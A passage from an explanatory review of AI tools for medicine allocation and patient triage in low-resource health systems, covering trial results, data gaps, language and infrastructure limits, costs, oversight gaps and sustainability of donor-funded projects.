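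The main difficulty was that, at the time of the first allocation, the researchers had at most 37 monthly figures for each medicine at each facility, with many gaps. They trained the model on all facilities together, so that forecasts for a clinic with few records could draw on data from the others. Where records were poor, they also adjusted the forecast towards an estimate based on the number of people living nearby. Otherwise, the clinics with the worst records, often in the poorest areas, would have had the least reliable forecasts.

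In 2023, the government chose 5 of its 16 districts at random to use the tool first. Chung and colleagues compared 312 facilities there with 746 elsewhere. No one records patients who leave without medicine, so they measured consumption, reasoning that if demand is fixed, each extra dose used reduces unmet demand by one dose. Consumption rose by an estimated 19%, and other methods of analysis gave 15% to 27%. With only five districts using the tool first, one unusual district could shift the estimate. The study did not measure whether patients' health improved.

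The gain was 36% at larger facilities and not statistically significant at smaller ones. Facilities that had run out of something before gained 32%. The share of facilities running out did not change significantly, but the researchers had deliberately not tried to reduce it. For example, if a hospital needs 1,000 doses, nine small clinics need 50 each, and only 450 doses exist, giving them all to the clinics would leave only one facility short, but the hospital would get nothing.

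Their own aim of minimising unmet demand is also incomplete. It stops medicine piling up where nobody needs it, but once every dose will be used, someone still has to decide who goes short. In that example, 1,000 doses of demand go unmet whether the hospital or the clinics get the whole stock.

### Reassessing patients while they wait

*Exploring an AI-driven dynamic triage system for real-time patient risk reassessment* (Nwadinigwe, Oduoye and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would recalculate each patient's risk whenever new readings, test results or notes arrived. Staff ordinarily triage a patient once and rarely revise the level. In the example of the patient with a blood clot who collapsed after two hours in the waiting room, reassessment after one hour might have caught the change.

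This paper combines a proposal with a narrative review of 38 studies, and the researchers didn't test a system. The review was meant to exclude patients from richer countries but also describes using evidence from those countries, so its favourable results for AI may not apply to the hospitals the proposal is meant for. Its most useful figures are cited from other work and describe the existing problem. In some poorer settings, staff under-triage 25–30% of patients, and some hospitals record vital signs for fewer than a quarter of children. The missing vital signs are a problem for the proposal, because software can't reassess a child without repeated measurements.

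### Missing readings and paper records

Missing readings would also violate assumptions built into existing systems. *TriAgent*, for example, was trained on Boston records in which a missing reading is a warning sign. In a hospital with one working oximeter, a missing reading mostly means that nobody had the oximeter. A model trained on the Boston pattern could treat it as a warning sign for most of the patients waiting. Penda set missing vital signs to trigger a red alert, which works in clinics that have the equipment. Where staff cannot take the reading, they can only dismiss the alert, and they would soon dismiss other alerts too.

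Penda has had electronic records since 2017, but some clinicians there used to write their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Korom and colleagues report that staff needed coaching to type notes during the visit, because advice that arrived later was hard to act on. A clinic that uses paper records would need someone to enter every patient's details before any agent could start.

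Dictation could help clinicians document care faster. In an account it contributed to PATH's review, the company Intron Health reports that 34 clinicians using its speech software in eight Nigerian hospitals cut documentation from 8.3 to 3.2 minutes per patient. Fewer than 15% of words were wrong in live use. That is good for noisy wards with varied accents, but 15% is still about one word in seven, and any wrong word could be a dose or the word "not".

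### Local languages and different diseases

In India, testers watched community health workers try out a chatbot for pregnancy care. A worker asked in Telugu about vomiting, *vanthulu*. The speech software transcribed the word as *panthulu*, and the chatbot answered about vaginal discharge. An audit agent could catch an error like that only if it had the recording and a model that worked well in Telugu. PATH cites tests in which GPT-4o scored 12–20 percentage points lower on medical reasoning in African and South Asian languages than in English.

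The diseases also differ. Sixty per cent of the patients in the AI Consult trial had a fever or infection, and a fever that suggests influenza in Boston could well be malaria in Nigeria. Models need testing on local cases, and researchers have started to collect them. Besides *IyàwóBench*, there is a set of 5,609 questions from 101 Rwandan community health workers. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses this set to compare five language models with local clinicians.

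*A Framework for AI-Driven Health Triage to Improve Healthcare Access and Affordability* (Rahman, Ahamed and colleagues) tested a simpler decision in Bangladesh, whether someone should see a doctor or could manage with medicine from a pharmacy. On 247 cases from local pharmacies, a combination of standard prediction models was right 94.6% of the time and a small language model 81.0%. However, the standard models received structured data, while the language model received the patients' stories. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difficulty of turning a story into data, which an intake agent would have to do.

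Even the triage scale may not suit a low-resource clinic. At question C of the ESI, the nurse estimates how many types of resource a patient will need, and many rural clinics have no scanner and few blood tests. The patient with the swollen leg could drop to level 5 if the nurse counts only what the clinic has. If the nurse instead counts what a full department would use, the patient stays at level 3, but the level doesn't show that the scan has to be done in another town. Nwadinigwe and colleagues consider the South African Triage Scale, which relies on vital signs and clinical signs, better suited to such places, though it too needs someone to take the readings.

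### Power, networks and the price of many calls

More than half of health facilities in low- and middle-income countries have intermittent power and connectivity, according to PATH's *AI and Public Health* (2026). A multi-agent system is more exposed to these interruptions than a single model because it makes more calls. If each call has a 98% chance of succeeding and failures are independent, ten calls all succeed only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Retrying would fix most brief failures, but a power cut stops every agent at once.

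Slow networks are also a problem. When many Penda clinicians used AI Consult at once, its answers came too late to be useful, and engineers had to rework the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Ten such calls in sequence would take about half a minute.

How much a power outage matters depends on the task. Penn Today's *Transforming healthcare logistics with low cost AI* lists a widespread electricity outage among the disruptions to Sierra Leone's medicine supply. Staff can delay a quarterly allocation until power returns, but they have to triage patients during the outage, so a clinic needs a printed list of danger signs that staff still practise using.

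Running costs are low per patient but rise with the number of model calls. AI Consult cost about 4 US cents per patient in the trial. Penda's clinics made more than 8,000 model calls a day for a little over 1,000 visits, or roughly eight per visit, so each call cost about half a cent. At that price, a panel of agents that made 50 calls per patient would cost 25 cents a patient. For a clinic with 100 patients a day, that is about $9,100 a year, compared with $1,500 for AI Consult. Sierra Leone's tool runs nationwide on a server that costs $30 a month, or $360 a year.

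### Small models that run locally

A small model on the hospital's own computer can run without a network connection and keeps patient data in the building. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, 2026) evaluated eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 2,083 visits from the Boston database. It used about 1,250 visits for extra training and about 420 for testing. The table gives the best result for three of the models and for a 2025 commercial model that had no extra training.

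| Model | Matched the nurse's level before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.4% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.1% | 66.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.6% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.7% | – |

The lead over Claude is only about 14 patients and could be chance. Once trained, the smallest model did about as well as the others, which is more interesting because a model of that size can run on an ordinary laptop. None of the models was good at identifying the sickest patients. The trained Mistral model identified 8 of the 33 patients at level 1, while Claude identified none and placed most of them at level 2.

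These records come from a well-equipped American hospital, and the symptoms were taken from discharge notes. A rural hospital would need its own set of about 1,250 visits with triage levels it trusted. One that keeps paper records and has no formal triage lacks both the notes and the levels, but it could start by having experienced nurses label a few months of arrivals. Running several agents on the same laptop might not be worthwhile, because panels made up of copies of one small model did worse than a single copy in the American children's hospital study and took far longer.

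### Nobody to escalate to, and nothing to allocate

Tiered systems depend on having someone more knowledgeable to take hard cases. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues. Suppose 20 clinics each escalate five cases a day to one doctor by phone, and each call takes five minutes. The calls would take 500 minutes, which is longer than the doctor's 480-minute shift. The hospital would have to set a stricter threshold for escalation, or decide in advance what a clinic should do when no one answers, such as sending the patient to the nearest hospital.

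PATH describes tools for community health workers that flagged every case as high-risk, which left the workers overwhelmed and with no clear next step. In many health systems, these workers are allowed to triage patients but not to decide on treatment, so they cannot act on an alert that tells them to start a drug.

A correct recommendation may also be impossible to follow because a bed or drug is unavailable. At the Smart Triage hospitals, the biggest obstacles to prompt treatment were shortages of supplies and staff. Laboratories ran out of supplies, and some families could not pay for the drug. Staff in Uganda installed an emergency medicine cabinet that they could open when the pharmacy was closed. In Sierra Leone, researchers visited a small health post and found it closed two days in a row.

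An allocation agent in a low-resource hospital has to check what is in stock before it recommends anything. It should also record what the patient needed as well as what they received, so that shortages don't distort later forecasts.

### Imperfect AI or no clinician

Supporters of early deployment argue that the fair comparison is with no care at all. Where clinicians see patients in order of arrival, even a mediocre tool could help. Suppose 40 patients are waiting for one clinician, two of them are critical, and an AI system flags ten people, including one of the two. If the clinician sees patients in order of arrival, a critical patient has an average of 19.5 people ahead of them. If the clinician sees the flagged patients first, the flagged critical patient has an average of 4.5 people ahead of them and the missed one has 24.5. At ten minutes per patient, the flagged patient's average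 wait drops from 195 minutes to 45, and the missed patient's rises to 245.

On average, critical patients are better off with the AI. In this example, the same is true of any tool that flags critical patients more often than patients in general, a standard that is very easy to meet. But a critical patient the tool misses is worse off than with no AI, and a "not urgent" label may also stop a passing nurse from checking more closely. The Pakistani trial suggests that training may not prevent this.

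Errors like this are hard to find where oversight is weak. The missed patient may give up and go home, and the clinic may never hear what happened. Penda's routine follow-up calls reached only about 39% of patients. The trial had research assistants who kept phoning, and it lost touch with fewer than 1%. The trial's simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. A clinic with 100 patients a day would need nearly three years to see that many.

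Without AI, many patients in these settings would still get some form of care. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. For them, the alternative to AI was an overstretched clinician. In Bangladesh, about 65% of people get care from informal providers, according to Rahman and colleagues, so the alternative there is often a nearby medicine seller. None of these projects compared AI alone with either alternative, and in Kenya, Uganda and Sierra Leone, trained staff made the final decisions.

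The argument for imperfect AI therefore seems strongest where there is really no triage and the tool only changes the order of the queue or urges people to seek care. It is much weaker for a tool that sends patients home or replaces a nurse the hospital could have hired. In either case, someone should follow up a random sample of the patients the tool did not flag. At Penda's response rate, reaching ten of them a day means calling about 26, and those who don't answer may include patients who have died.

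### Regulators, and who keeps the system running

Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope. The trial still had oversight from several bodies, including an ethics committee, two county governments, a national research commission and an independent safety board that could recommend stopping it. But those bodies were overseeing a study, and when a study ends, a clinic can keep using the tool with much less scrutiny.

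PATH finds gaps of this kind in how governments in many countries validate, approve and later monitor health AI. A small regulator would find a multi-agent system harder to assess than AI Consult, because changing one agent's instructions or model can alter what all the others receive. A regulator with few technical staff could still ask for simple things, such as test results from local patients, notice of every model change and a named person who can switch the system off.

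Most projects also start as donor-funded pilots, and many end when the funding runs out. *IyàwóBench* gives the example of Babylon Health, a digital health company whose service in Rwanda ended in 2023 after the company collapsed financially. In Sierra Leone, an earlier project with US government funding spent about five years on software for the medicine supply chain and reached only about 8% of facilities.

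The later allocation tool has done better. Its developers used data the government already collected, presented the results in a format staff knew, and needed no extra workers. It went nationwide within months, and Penn Today reports that the government now fully owns it.

Ownership would give a ministry less control over a team of language-model agents. The ministry could own the instructions, rules and records, but if the agents ran on a rented model, a foreign company would still set the price and decide when to retire the version the ministry had tested. An open model on local machines would remove that dependence, but the ministry would then need people who could maintain it, and such people are often as hard to find as doctors.
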